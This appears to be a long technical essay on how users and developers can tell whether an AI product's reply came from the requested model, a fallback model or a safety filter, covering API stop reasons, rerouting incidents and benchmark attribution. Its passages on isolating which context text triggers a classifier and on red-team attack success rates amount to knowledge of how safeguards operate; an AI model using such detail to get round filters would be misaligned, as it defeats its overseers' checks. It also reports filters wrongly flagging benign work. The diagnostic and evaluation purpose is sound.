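Let *d*(*s*) be what the display shows in state *s*, and *a*(*s*) the useful next step. Two states *s* and *t* invite mode confusion when

*d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*) but *a*(*s*) ≠ *a*(*t*)

States that look alike can stay merged if they call for the same step. If either of two filters could have blocked a request and the student would do the same thing in both cases, she doesn't need to know which one blocked it.

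With a text-only display, the student can distinguish only three groups among the seven states. The largest group contains normal, fallback, sticky-routed and silently modified answers. If the fallback model gives a weak answer, she may keep retrying, hoping the requested model will do better, although each attempt goes to the fallback model. She may also blame the requested model and stop using it. If the fallback model's answer is fluent but wrong, she may trust it as much as she has learned to trust the stronger model's answers.

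Model refusals and blocks before output form another group, because the user sees an apology in both cases. Users typically go wrong here by rewording a prompt when an attached file caused the problem. Origin, a company that examined how Anthropic's coding tool switches models, points out that the safety check reads attached files and search results as well as the latest message. If the student has attached lecture notes on nerve agents, rephrasing her question won't remove the text that triggers the filter. She may also make the opposite mistake, deleting her notes and opening a new conversation when the generator declined only because her question was ambiguous and one sentence about her course would have clarified it.

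Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. It involves the aircraft's trim system, which adjusts the tail to hold the nose up or down. Pulling back on the control column stopped the movement if a faulty autopilot was forcing the nose down, but not if a program called MCAS was. The designers could predict what would happen in each case, but a pilot who did not know which system was acting could not. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. In the study assistant, rewording likewise works sometimes after an apology, which encourages the student to keep trying it when it can't work.

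The fragment is alone in its group only because the list is limited to seven states. A lost connection or a limit on reply length can also leave half a sentence, so the student may ask the assistant to continue and run into the same filter. Developers should therefore include ordinary faults in their lists, along with combinations of states, such as a model refusal prompted by a warning that a filter inserted.

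A notice shown when the system switches to the fallback model separates the fallback answer from the others, which leaves four groups of states. Normal answers, later turns under sticky routing and silently modified answers still look the same. After reading the notice on her toxin question, the student asks about her essay and sees no notice. She may reasonably conclude that the requested model is back and trust the reply for that reason. If she instead assumes that the fallback model is still answering when the requested model has returned, she may start a new conversation and lose useful context.

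Memory gives her only limited help. If the conversation has contained no notice, she can rule out sticky routing. Once a notice has appeared, she knows only that either model might be answering. Andre and Degani set a stricter standard in their analysis of the cruise control, where they assumed that users should be able to track a system's state from its display without remembering its past behaviour. A label on every reply meets that standard, at least for model switches, but a one-time notice does not.

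A model picker can also serve as a lasting sign. According to Anthropic's help pages, the picker in its chat app stays on Opus after an automatic switch from Fable. Users who look at it can therefore tell sticky routing from a normal answer. They may still make the smaller mistake of selecting Fable again, which can trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. Designers can sometimes remove a state altogether. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a setting that pauses the conversation when a filter flags a message, so that the user can choose whether to edit it or send it to a less capable model.

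**A full record** lets users tell apart every pair of states except a normal answer and a silently modified one, which look the same if nobody logs the modification. This is likely to mislead developers, since few students would read such a record. A developer who sees a run of poor answers and finds no filter action in the record might rule out the filter and spend days rewriting the prompt. A record that looks complete can therefore make this mistake more likely than the text-only display, with which the developer might still have suspected the filter.

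Developers can also misread real records. Anthropic, for instance, returns a filter block as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", which many developers would take to mean that the language model itself refused.

### Causes that a state diagram misses

The table compares states with displays, so it mostly reveals missing information. It can't show whether the student will understand a notice or why the app failed to display one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards during design, covers more of these causes.

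*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) sets out the theory behind STPA. Accidents increasingly happen when every component works as designed but the components interact badly, so engineers should treat safety as a problem of control and not only of component failure. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the system's current state and updates that model from feedback. A decision that is sensible according to the model can be dangerous if the model is wrong.

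In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to systems that people and automation control together, using the Boeing 777 autopilot as an example. Basnight (2025) reproduces their general diagram in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*. In the diagram, the person receives feedback from the controlled process both directly and through the automation. The automation updates its own model from sensors, the person's inputs and its earlier actions. An analyst follows each path to look for ways the person's model could come to differ from the automation's.

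STPA has four steps. For the study assistant, they might go like this:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss might be that the student gives a patient wrong information. The hazard is that she relies on a weaker model's answer without checking it.
2. **Draw the control structure.** It includes the student, the app, the filter, the router and the generator. It also includes the developer who writes the app's messages and the company that retrains the filter.
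3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each action and considers what happens if the controller omits it, performs it in the wrong situation, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late. A router that keeps a conversation on the fallback model long after the topic has changed is applying an action for too long.
4. **Find scenarios that could lead to those actions.** Basnight uses four classes of scenario, developed by John Thomas.

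STPA's contribution is clearest in its four classes of scenario. In the first, the student receives correct feedback but acts wrongly, for example because she thinks a notice applied to only one answer. In the second, feedback is missing, late or wrong, perhaps because the app discards the field that names the model. In the third, she chooses correctly but her choice has no effect, as when she selects a model and the router overrides her. In the fourth, her message reaches the requested model, but a silent modification makes the model perform badly.

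Basnight gives an example in which a pilot receives correct feedback but still acts wrongly. Tiltrotor aircraft tilt their rotors up to hover and forward to fly like an aeroplane. In her hypothetical design, the automation that tilts the rotors disengages at a hover and indicates this to the pilot. A pilot who suddenly abandons a landing may still believe the automation is engaged and use the thrust lever to control speed, when the lever now controls height. Checking a table of states and displays would not reveal this problem, because the two states look different.

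Some causes of mode confusion lie outside both the display and the user's mind. In December 2000, a hydraulic line burst on a US Marine Corps V-22 Osprey, and warning lights prompted the crew to press a reset button. Each press made the flight computer change the angle of the rotor blades, which disturbed the aircraft further. The crew pressed the button nine times before the aircraft crashed, killing all four people on board. Basnight asks why the pilots' training had taught them to keep pressing it.

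A help page that tells students to "try rewording your question" after every apology could cause a much milder version of this problem. The page's author would appear in an STPA control structure but probably not in a state diagram. The same is true of a misunderstanding in which the filter's provider and the app's developer each expect the other to explain a block. The student would then see an empty reply even though both components worked as intended.

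There is still little evidence for using STPA in this role. The examples from the 777 and the tiltrotor show that analysts can find plausible scenarios, but not that the resulting designs confuse fewer people. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a developer with forty scenarios still has to decide which ones deserve attention. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that as distributed systems grow more complex, they expose a basic limitation of STPA, which assumes that designers can identify most hazardous scenarios in advance. This objection has some force for language models, because providers can change a filter after the analysis is finished. It is a reason to repeat the analysis after such changes rather than skip it.

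### What the developer of an app may lack

Both methods need an accurate account of the machine. Bredereke and Lankenau had no requirements document for their wheelchair, so they worked backwards from its source code. A developer who builds on another company's model can't do this. The provider's documentation may list blocks and fallback but omit a silent modification, and tests can reveal only differences large enough to stand out from the generator's normal variation. STPA has the same weakness, because an analyst can't include an undisclosed controller in the diagram.

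The formal method also requires agreement on what the events are. Pilots and cockpit designers don't argue about whether a light came on, but two teachers may disagree about whether an answer is worse than usual. So an app developer will usually get more from the table than from a model checker. A full check makes more sense for parts with definite states, such as routing rules and the app's handling of blocks.

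Bredereke and Lankenau obtained the user's mental model from a single expert who could write it in the formal language himself, and they accept that this hid any confusions specific to novices. After fixing the problems they found, they used the model checker to search some 100,000 states and prove that no mode confusion remained. The proof holds only for that user, and only while his mental model stays the same. A chat product may have millions of users, many of whom have read no instructions.

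Interviews with a few users would give a developer realistic mental models to start from. One student might believe that a single assistant writes everything. Another might know about fallback but think it lasts for only one message. The developer can go through the table once for each belief and mark where that belief would lead the user to the wrong next step.

The missing information about the machine is harder to replace. A developer can ask the provider to list every action its filters can take, including those that leave no trace in the response, and to give notice when the list changes. If the provider won't supply the list, the developer should keep an "undisclosed change" row in the table next to each kind of complete answer.

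## Working out which component stopped or changed a reply

When a reply stops early or seems worse than usual, the data returned with it is usually much better evidence of what happened than the text on the screen. The main example here is the Claude API, the interface through which a developer's program sends requests to Claude, because Anthropic documents this data in detail.

It's best to start with saved records and leave experiments until last. A new request may go to a different model from the original, and with some providers a series of flagged requests makes later checks stricter, so an experiment can change the behavior the developer is trying to measure.

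### Save the raw response

Many apps save only the text of a reply, but the developer needs the whole request as the app sent it and the whole response as the provider sent it. On the troubleshooting page for its cybersecurity access program, OpenAI asks customers for the exact model name, the full error message, the request ID, and the time and time zone. These are a sensible minimum to log with any provider.

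If the app streams replies, it should save every event in the stream. When a Claude filter blocks a reply partway through and a second model continues it, the opening event has already been sent with the requested model's name. The second model's name appears only in a marker in the middle of the stream and in the usage record at the end. An app that reads the model's name from the opening event will log the wrong model for the text the second one wrote.

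A developer can start by checking the HTTP status, the code a web server returns with every response. If no response arrived, the developer should suspect the network or the app before the filter. On the Claude API, a status of 400 means the request failed a validation check, which can include a copyright check. Rate limits and overloads produce their own errors.

A status of 200, which means success, does not rule out a filter block. Anthropic returns blocks with this status, and in a batch job a blocked request counts as "succeeded". A dashboard that tracks only error rates could show no errors even if the filter stopped a tenth of the app's requests.

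### Read the stop reason and the serving model

Each Claude response has a `stop_reason` field, which usually shows why a reply ends mid-sentence. The value "end_turn" means the model finished normally, "max_tokens" means the reply reached its length limit, and "tool_use" means the model has asked the app to run a tool. A reply cut off with "max_tokens" needs a higher limit, but if the value is "refusal", the filter probably stopped it.

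A response with "refusal" also carries an object called `stop_details`, which may give one of five categories:

- "cyber" covers malware, exploits and similar material.
- "bio" covers dangerous laboratory methods and other biological harm.
- "frontier_llm" covers help with developing competing AI models.
- "reasoning_extraction" covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply.
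- "general_harms" covers other parts of the usage policy.

The category can also be null (empty), which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value for blocks that fit no named category. Code that detects blocks by looking for a category will therefore miss some, so it should test the stop reason instead. The object may also include a readable explanation, which an app can display but shouldn't search for keywords, because Anthropic changes the wording.

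Anthropic's billing rules give a clue about whether a block was a mistake. The company charges for a block that arrives before any output only if its category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", where it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. This is weak evidence that a "cyber" block is slightly more likely to be a mistake, since a category with little traffic can have few false positives even if a large share of its blocks are mistaken.

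The developer should then compare the response's `model` field with the model the app requested. If the names differ, a fallback model produced the returned message. If they match, the requested model produced it, but this doesn't rule out inserted text or a silent modification.

### Anthropic's conflicting accounts of a model refusal

This reading of the stop reason assumes that "refusal" always means a filter block, but Anthropic's documents conflict on this. Bricken, Murag and Grace wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's site dated 9 June 2026, that filter blocks and the model's own refusals both produce the stop reason "refusal". According to Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals, however, the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, and "refusal" indicates a classifier block.

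The streaming guide has no date, but its sample code calls Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after the June guide, so somebody has edited it since. The June guide shows no correction. It also differs from Anthropic's current documentation in ways that suggest it has simply aged:

| | June 2026 guide | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Three | Five |
| Charge for a block before any output | None | Input tokens, in three categories |
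| Fallback before any output, when streaming | No marker in the stream | A marker comes first, and the opening event names the fallback model |

The current account is therefore more likely to be right about model refusals too, although Anthropic may have changed the behaviour or may treat some models differently. A developer can partly check this by instructing the model to decline questions about cheese, asking it about cheese, and reading the stop reason. If it is "end_turn", refusals caused by instructions arrive as ordinary text. Refusals that come from training could still work differently.

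A March 2026 copy of Anthropic's documentation for the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, attributes a filter's block to the model. It defines "refusal" as the model declining the request, and its sample code prints "The model declined this request." A developer who copied that code would have told users that the generator refused when a filter had blocked the reply. Anthropic may have revised the page since.

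Until Anthropic clarifies this, a "refusal" stop reason with a named category is good evidence that a filter blocked the reply, and "refusal" with a null category probably means the same. Ordinary text with "end_turn" suggests that the reply came from the generator, provided the developer reads it in the raw response. An apology that appears on the screen but not in the raw response came from the app.

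In Managed Agents, an Anthropic product that runs agent sessions, a blocked turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", and its `stop_details` can be null. Anthropic tells developers using this product to count a turn as refused if either field contains "refusal". It doesn't say whether both signals can be missing from the same turn. If they can, a blocked turn would look like a finished one, so "end_turn" is weaker evidence that a turn finished normally here than in the ordinary API.

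### Inspect the record of each attempt

One response can involve several models. When a developer turns on Anthropic's server-side fallback, the `usage.iterations` array lists every attempt. An entry of type "message" is an ordinary attempt, and an entry of type "fallback_message" means a fallback model ran.

| Entries in the array | Stop reason | What happened | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
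| "message" for the requested model only | "end_turn" | The requested model wrote the whole reply | Fallback and sticky routing |
| "message", then "fallback_message" | "end_turn" | A filter stopped the requested model on this turn, and a fallback model answered | An overload of the requested model as the reason for the switch |
| "fallback_message" only | "end_turn" | Sticky routing sent the turn straight to the fallback model | A new block of the requested model on this turn |
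| "message", then "fallback_message" | "refusal" | The fallback model's attempt ended in a refusal too | A missing fallback setting |

The second row rules out an overload because only a classifier's decision triggers this kind of fallback. If the requested model is overloaded, the developer gets an error instead.

Sticky routing is the easiest case to miss. When a switch happens during a turn, the reply contains a fallback marker that lists both models and the category of the block. A later turn under sticky routing has no marker, because no model declined anything on that turn. Code that searches replies for markers will therefore count the first fallback in a conversation and miss the rest. The array records them all, so Bricken and colleagues recommend using it to track which model served each turn.

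As the last row of the table shows, the array has to be read together with the stop reason. A "fallback_message" entry proves that a fallback model ran, but that model may also have refused. A response can also end in "refusal" because the fallback model was overloaded or had reached its rate limit. In that case, the `recommended_model` field names a model to try directly, and the developer should check capacity before rewriting the prompt.

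When a filter blocks a non-streamed reply partway through, the service deletes the first model's partial text, so the filter appears to have fired before any output. The first model's entry in the array still includes the number of deleted tokens. If that number is above zero, the filter acted after the model had started writing, and the reply is at least as likely as the request to have caused the block.

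Some developers write their own retry code instead. Each attempt then returns a separate response, so an app that saves only the last one loses the block that explains it.

### Check everything in the context

By this stage the developer often knows that a filter fired but not which text triggered it. Since filters check more than the newest message, the developer should read the whole request exactly as the app sent it, including the tool descriptions, rather than the prompt template in the source code.

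If the app leaves a blocked turn in the conversation, that turn keeps causing blocks on later messages. For example, a student asks about botulinum toxin and gets an apology, then writes "OK, can you fix my commas?" and gets another. Someone who looks only at the second exchange could wrongly blame the request about commas, so the developer should start with the first "refusal" in the conversation's log.

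The category of a block helps narrow down its cause. A "reasoning_extraction" block usually comes from wording that asks the model to put its thinking into the reply, for example in a scratchpad section before the answer or a "reasoning" field in a tool's input. Developers often add such wording to improve answers or help with debugging, then forget it's there.

The settings in a request matter as much as its text. Anthropic's fallback can't be turned on for a whole account, so every request has to include the setting. Bricken and colleagues warn that the code for retries, regenerated answers and calls after a tool result often builds its own requests and omits it. The student might then get an answer when she types a question and an apology when she presses "regenerate", even though the same filter fired both times.

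If an app runs several agents at once, each agent falls back separately. One may be running on Opus while the others are still on Fable, so the developer has to check the agent that produced the odd result, not just the session.

Switching to a fallback model can also remove earlier reasoning from the conversation. Claude's replies can include "thinking blocks", which hold the model's reasoning before it answers. A fallback model can't read the ones from Claude Fable 5.1, so the API drops them. If a long task gets worse after a fallback, the lost reasoning may be part of the cause, along with the fallback model being weaker.

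The saved request doesn't include any instructions the provider added afterwards, so not finding an instruction there rules out only the developer's own text as its source.

### Run controlled comparisons

If the records still fit two or three explanations, the developer can change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. The first step is to resend the saved request several times without changes. If the filter blocks it every time, later comparisons will be easy to interpret. If it sometimes passes, the block may have depended on the particular reply the generator wrote, and a single success after a change is weak evidence that the change caused it.

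If a change had no effect and the filter still blocked half of all attempts, five passes in a row would happen by luck about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Five runs are therefore enough to detect a large effect, but not to show that a problem has gone away. Even after 20 passes in a row, the true block rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

A good next test is to send the newest message alone in a new conversation. If the filter blocks it, the message is enough to cause the block. If it passes, something else in the context is necessary, and the developer can look for it by removing half of the remaining material at a time. Four rounds will find one responsible item among 16. Halving fails if two items cause a block only in combination, which can happen when a classifier judges the whole exchange. A sign of this is that each half passes separately but the full request is blocked.

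To test for sticky routing, the developer can resend the request without the fallback setting. Anthropic applies sticky routing only to requests that include this setting, so the requested model will run. If that model answers, the earlier routing decision explains the switch, and the current conversation no longer triggers the filter. If the response is a refusal, the flagged text is probably still in the conversation, and the developer hadn't seen the refusal because the fallback model was answering instead.

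Everything else has to stay the same, including the API key and the project. OpenAI gives approved security professionals lighter safeguards on some models, but in its API these depend on the project and on a setting in each request. If a developer leaves the setting out of a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, the standard safeguards apply, so the same prompt can be filtered differently from one request to the next.

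Comparisons are least useful for detecting a silent modification. If the developer asks matched questions in a flagged subject and a neighbouring one, and the answers are worse only in the flagged subject, the cause could be a silent modification or the model knowing less about that subject. If the records show the requested model and no filter action, only the provider can determine the cause, and the developer's most useful step is to send it the request IDs.

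These tests should be few and use harmless material where possible. To the provider, a developer who sends twenty versions of a flagged request looks much like someone trying to get past the filter. If an account sends many such requests, OpenAI can run extra checks on everything it sends for a period, and new risky-looking activity extends that period. The extra checks may then affect the results of the developer's later tests.

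### What OpenAI's systems return

OpenAI makes the same basic distinction as Anthropic's streaming guide, between system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, and model-level refusals, in which the model responds but declines to help. Its signals differ from Anthropic's, and according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the safeguards in its API also differ from those in Codex, its coding agent.

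| | Claude API | OpenAI API, cybersecurity checks | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter block | Successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | Error with the code `cyber_policy` | "This content can't be shown" |
| Model refusal | Ordinary text, by the current guide | Ordinary reply | Ordinary reply |
| Sign of a different model | `model` field and `usage.iterations` | None documented for these checks | On-screen notice and the model name in logs |
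| How far the action can reach | One request, or a conversation for about an hour | One request, one end user or a whole organization | One request or a whole account |

The error code `cyber_policy` is easier to notice than an unusual stop reason in a successful response, but it doesn't always mean the same thing. For most organizations, it means that OpenAI has temporarily suspended access to the model after suspicious activity passed a threshold. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain an organization's data, the code can also mean that a filter stopped a single request, possibly in the middle of a stream. You can usually tell which happened by sending a plainly harmless request. If that fails with the same code, access is suspended, and changing the prompt won't help.

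A suspension can also be unrelated to the person who sees the error. If an app doesn't send OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, one user's activity can lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organization's access.

Developers who build on Google's or Microsoft's platforms need to look up the same four items in those companies' documentation. Code written for one provider may not detect another's blocks, since Anthropic reports them in successful responses while OpenAI returns errors.

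### The GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting

In February 2026, Codex users had to make this diagnosis with hardly any help from the product. On 5 February, OpenAI announced that automated monitors would look for suspicious cyber activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, alongside the model's own safety training. It warned that these measures might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them, but didn't mention that those users might get a different model.

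A week later, a subscriber reported on the forum Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026) that Codex had worked normally in the morning but became much slower in the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the completed response listed its model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". They had been using GPT-5.3-Codex and reported seeing no notice of a change. A later comment reported that the rerouting had come back even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI.

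The log entry is strong evidence about which model answered, but it doesn't include a reason for the switch. The subscriber could only link to a bug report and a social media post that might explain it. An Anthropic-style record with the category of the block would have shown both which model answered and why the switch happened.

The slowness was much weaker evidence, because heavy load and rerouting both slow a system down, and nobody could tell them apart without looking at the model's name. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user had found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether launch-day traffic was the cause, which could well have been right.

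Someone in the same thread passed on a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that the company planned to add notices to all versions of Codex to tell users about the rerouting. According to a March 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, only the latest test version of the command-line program had these notices, and the other versions would get them "in the next few days". A June copy, OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, had the same sentence. Either the work took much longer than planned or nobody had updated the page. In both cases, a developer couldn't assume that a request without a notice hadn't been rerouted.

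OpenAI acknowledged that "legitimate or non-cybersecurity activity may occasionally be flagged". It asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command and expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter wrote that a bug had flagged some users by mistake and that OpenAI had since fixed it. This may be true, but the commenter cited no statement from OpenAI to support it.

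False flags continued anyway. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an April blog post, collects reports from users who saw warnings while reorganizing an app's interface or preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. Users who see no warnings don't file such reports, so the collection shows that mistakes happened across many kinds of work but not how often they happened.

The flags were hard to diagnose partly because OpenAI applied many of them to accounts. If recent activity had triggered a check, an unrelated request could also go to GPT-5.2, and the user could not find the cause by studying the prompt. The blog post suggests having Codex run a trivial command such as "echo test" and reading the model's name in the output. If even that request goes to another model, the cause is probably the account's history, not the prompt.

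OpenAI planned to move from checks on accounts to checks on individual requests "in most cases", but has only partly done so. With some GPT-5.6 models, Codex now displays a message while an extra safety check runs, and may let the user retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only that control, and OpenAI's troubleshooting page still lists a notice about routing to a fallback model among the messages users may see. OpenAI also still checks whole accounts, and these checks can temporarily apply to every request, whatever its subject.

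The most important change for a user in the February subscriber's position is that a slow response now often comes with an explanation, though the model's name in the log is still better evidence than that explanation.

### An agent that stops after reading a harmless file

Suppose the study assistant's developer adds an agent, a program that lets the generator use tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. The agent runs on Claude Fable 5 through the ordinary API with server-side fallback turned on. It reads a file of lecture notes and calls the `save_card` tool once for each flashcard it writes. When the student gives it her notes on hand-washing, the agent reads the file and stops. It produces no flashcards, and there is no error in the app's log.

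The developer first suspects that something in the file triggered the filter, because the agent's last action was to read that file. But the generator might have judged the notes not worth making flashcards from, or the tool might have crashed.

The raw response has a status of 200, the stop reason "refusal" and the category "reasoning_extraction". This rules out a crash and a length limit, and the named category makes it very unlikely that the generator produced the refusal. The response also contains 41 output tokens, which are the beginning of a call to `save_card`. So the agent had finished with the file and was writing its first flashcard when the filter stopped it. The app discarded the incomplete call, as it should, so the file looked like the last step.

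The `model` field and the record of attempts show only Fable 5, so no fallback model ran. The developer checks whether the app left out the fallback setting on calls that follow a tool's result, but the setting is there. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the block remained in place.

The category also suggests what to look for in the context. The description of `save_card` includes a field called "reasoning", with the instruction "Write out your complete thinking about this card." The developer added the field months ago to help with debugging. The lecture notes contain nothing about reasoning.

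Four comparisons, with five runs each, test this explanation:

| File | "reasoning" field | Runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-washing notes | Present | 5 of 5 |
| Notes on bandages | Present | 5 of 5 |
| Hand-washing notes | Removed | 0 of 5 |
| Hand-washing notes | Restored | 5 of 5 |

The block can occur without the hand-washing file but seems to require the field. Restoring the field makes a coincidence less likely, such as Anthropic retraining the classifier between the second and third tests. The system prompt may also contribute, so the results don't show that such a field would cause a block in every agent.

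If the record had instead shown "end_turn" and a short closing message, the developer would next have checked the file for a line such as "Stop here and wait for your tutor", which the generator might have taken as an instruction. If the stream had ended with no stop reason, the most likely cause would have been a connection problem. On Managed Agents, the developer would have had to check `stop_details` before relying on "end_turn".

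Anthropic still allows developers to ask for a short explanation of an answer, so the developer replaces the "reasoning" field with one that asks for a single sentence on why the card is useful. Before restarting the agent, the developer deletes the blocked turn from the saved conversation, because the half-written call could trigger the filter again and make it look as if the repair had failed.

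## Crediting test results to the right component

A developer can read the record of a single blocked reply, but a test score combines hundreds or thousands of replies, and readers who see only the score can't separate them. If a filter stopped some of the replies and a fallback model wrote others, most readers will still credit the whole score to the model named on the chart.

Evaluators therefore need to say whether a result describes the generator, the safety filters or the whole product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, for example, covers the same model in two forms. Fable 5 is the public version, with added filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights without those filters, and at launch only a small number of trusted partners could use it. For each test, Anthropic chose which form to report and labelled its choice.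 Only four of the more than twenty rows in a summary table give scores for both. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next release, describes the same arrangement.

### Testing the product and testing the generator

Anyone who wants to misuse a chat product has to get past all of its safeguards, so harm to the public depends on the whole product. Anthropic tested whole products with an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 with its harmlessness safeguards removed, which tried to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with the ordinary Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both under their default safeguards, but on only 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had designed the tasks so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 could usually complete them, so a failure would suggest that something had stopped the model, not that the task was too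 hard. The test doesn't separate model refusals from filter blocks, but that distinction isn't needed to measure how much help an attacker can get.

Claims about a model's abilities or values need to be based on tests of the generator alone. Adding a filter doesn't remove an ability, and the same weights can reach people without the filter. Trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to its unfiltered biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

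Anthropic reported scores from its cybersecurity tests only for Mythos 5 with the filters off. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser bugs into working attacks. A score for Fable 5 would mostly have measured Opus 4.8, the model it falls back to.

Anthropic also ran its main tests of the model's values on Mythos 5. In its launch announcement, it reasoned that Fable 5's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same. That inference is sound for the underlying model but weaker for the whole product, because the system card describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's.

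These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone deciding whether to let students use an app needs the product's results, while someone deciding how carefully to guard the weights needs the generator's. Results become misleading when an evaluator tests one and makes a claim about the other.

### How a filter changes the look of a generator

Let *g* be the share of harmful requests that a generator would answer, and *b* the share of those answers that the filter stops. The share of harmful requests that the product answers is then

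*h* = *g*(1 − *b*)

Suppose the study assistant's developer tries two generators on 1,000 harmful requests. Generator A would answer 300 of them, but its filter stops 285 of those answers, so 15 get through. Generator B would answer 20 and has no filter, so all 20 get through. A scores slightly safer on a product-level test, and A is safer as long as the filter works. If someone finds a way around the filter, A gives 300 harmful answers and B still gives 20.

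*b* also has to be measured on the harmful answers that this generator actually writes. A test on a standard set of harmful texts might give 95%, but if the disguised wording that gets harmful answers from the generator also helps them get past the filter, the real figure will be lower and the product will be less safe than the test suggests.

Filters can also make a generator look more cautious than it is. Suppose a filter blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests before the generator runs, and the generator declines 50 of the other 100. A report that "the model refused 95% of harmful requests" would be wrong, because the generator declined only half of the requests it received. That 50% rate isn't a fair estimate of its caution either. The requests that got past the filter were probably the mildest or the best disguised, and nobody knows how the generator would have responded to the 900 that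 were blocked.

Something similar may have happened in one of Anthropic's tests. An automated investigator made about 440 attempts to draw each of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 into misuse, with each model's production filters on. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible than the others, but its requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the transcripts. In a larger set of tests without filters, Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as Opus 4.8, so the filters are the most likely source of Fable 5's advantage. But the two sets of tests used different scenarios, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't measure the filters' effect.

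The filters' effect also depends on the test. On single harmful requests in 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 gave harmless replies 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margins of error. The added filters probably don't cover most of those areas. On the Claude.ai site, Fable 5's rate of harmless replies rose to 98.51%, while its refusals of acceptable requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. Anthropic attributes the safety improvement to the site's system prompt. This is plausible, but filter settings also vary between the site and the API, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect.

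### Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the missing 2.6 points

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests an AI agent on 89 command-line coding tasks. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 five times on each task, for 445 trials per model. It tested all three configurations at the "high" effort setting.

| Configuration | Score | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | The generator without the added filters |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% | The same weights with filters; 20.9% of trials switched to Opus 4.8 partway |
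| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | The fallback model from the start |

An obvious way to predict Fable 5's score is to weight the other two by how often each model finished the job:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

Fable 5's actual score was 2.6 points lower than this. At least four explanations fit the figures, so the gap doesn't show that switching models in the middle of a task lowers the score by that much.

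The flagged tasks may be unusual. The prediction uses Opus 4.8's average over all 89 tasks, but the filters flag work that looks like hacking, where Mythos 5 has its largest lead over Opus 4.8. In a test of writing attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

If the filters change nothing in the trials they don't flag, the whole 3.7-point difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 comes from the 20.9% of trials they do flag. Fable 5 must have scored about 17.7 points below Mythos 5 on those trials (3.7 ÷ 0.209). Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by 5.3 points across the benchmark, and it could do so by trailing by 17.7 points on the flagged trials and about 2 on the rest. In that case, Opus 4.8's weaker performance on the flagged trials would explain the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the switch itself would not have lowered Fable 5's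 score.

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, show how much the choice of tasks can affect a score. They made coding agents switch models partway through tasks and compared results only on tasks where a switch happened, since easy tasks often end before the switch. On the same benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 working alone scored 60.7% on the tasks that reached a switch from the weaker model to the stronger one, and 54.6% on those that reached a switch in the other direction. In Terminal-Bench, longer trials likewise give a filter more text to flag, and longer trials are probably harder.

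The best available evidence suggests that a stronger model followed by a fallback scores higher than the fallback alone, although the switch could do damage because the fallback inherits a half-finished job and a plan it might not have chosen. When Opus 4.7 started a task and Haiku 4.5 finished it, the pair scored 65.6%, against 54.6% for Haiku alone on the same tasks. For a pair of GPT-5.6 models, the scores were 81.0% and 63.6%. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 behaved like this, the simple prediction would be too low, and the missing points would be harder to explain.

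However, Ganz and colleagues switched models at preset points rather than when a filter was triggered, and their models differed more in ability than Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 do on Terminal-Bench. *AgentBaton* (2026) reports that the effect of a handoff depends on its direction and on how the earlier work is passed to the second model. When a stronger model hands over to a weaker one, the best way to pass on the work varies with the stronger model, perhaps because some models don't expose their full reasoning.

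In ExploitBench, the filters took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the stronger model could have done useful work first. Such a strong start is also relevant to Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's hacking performance is nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

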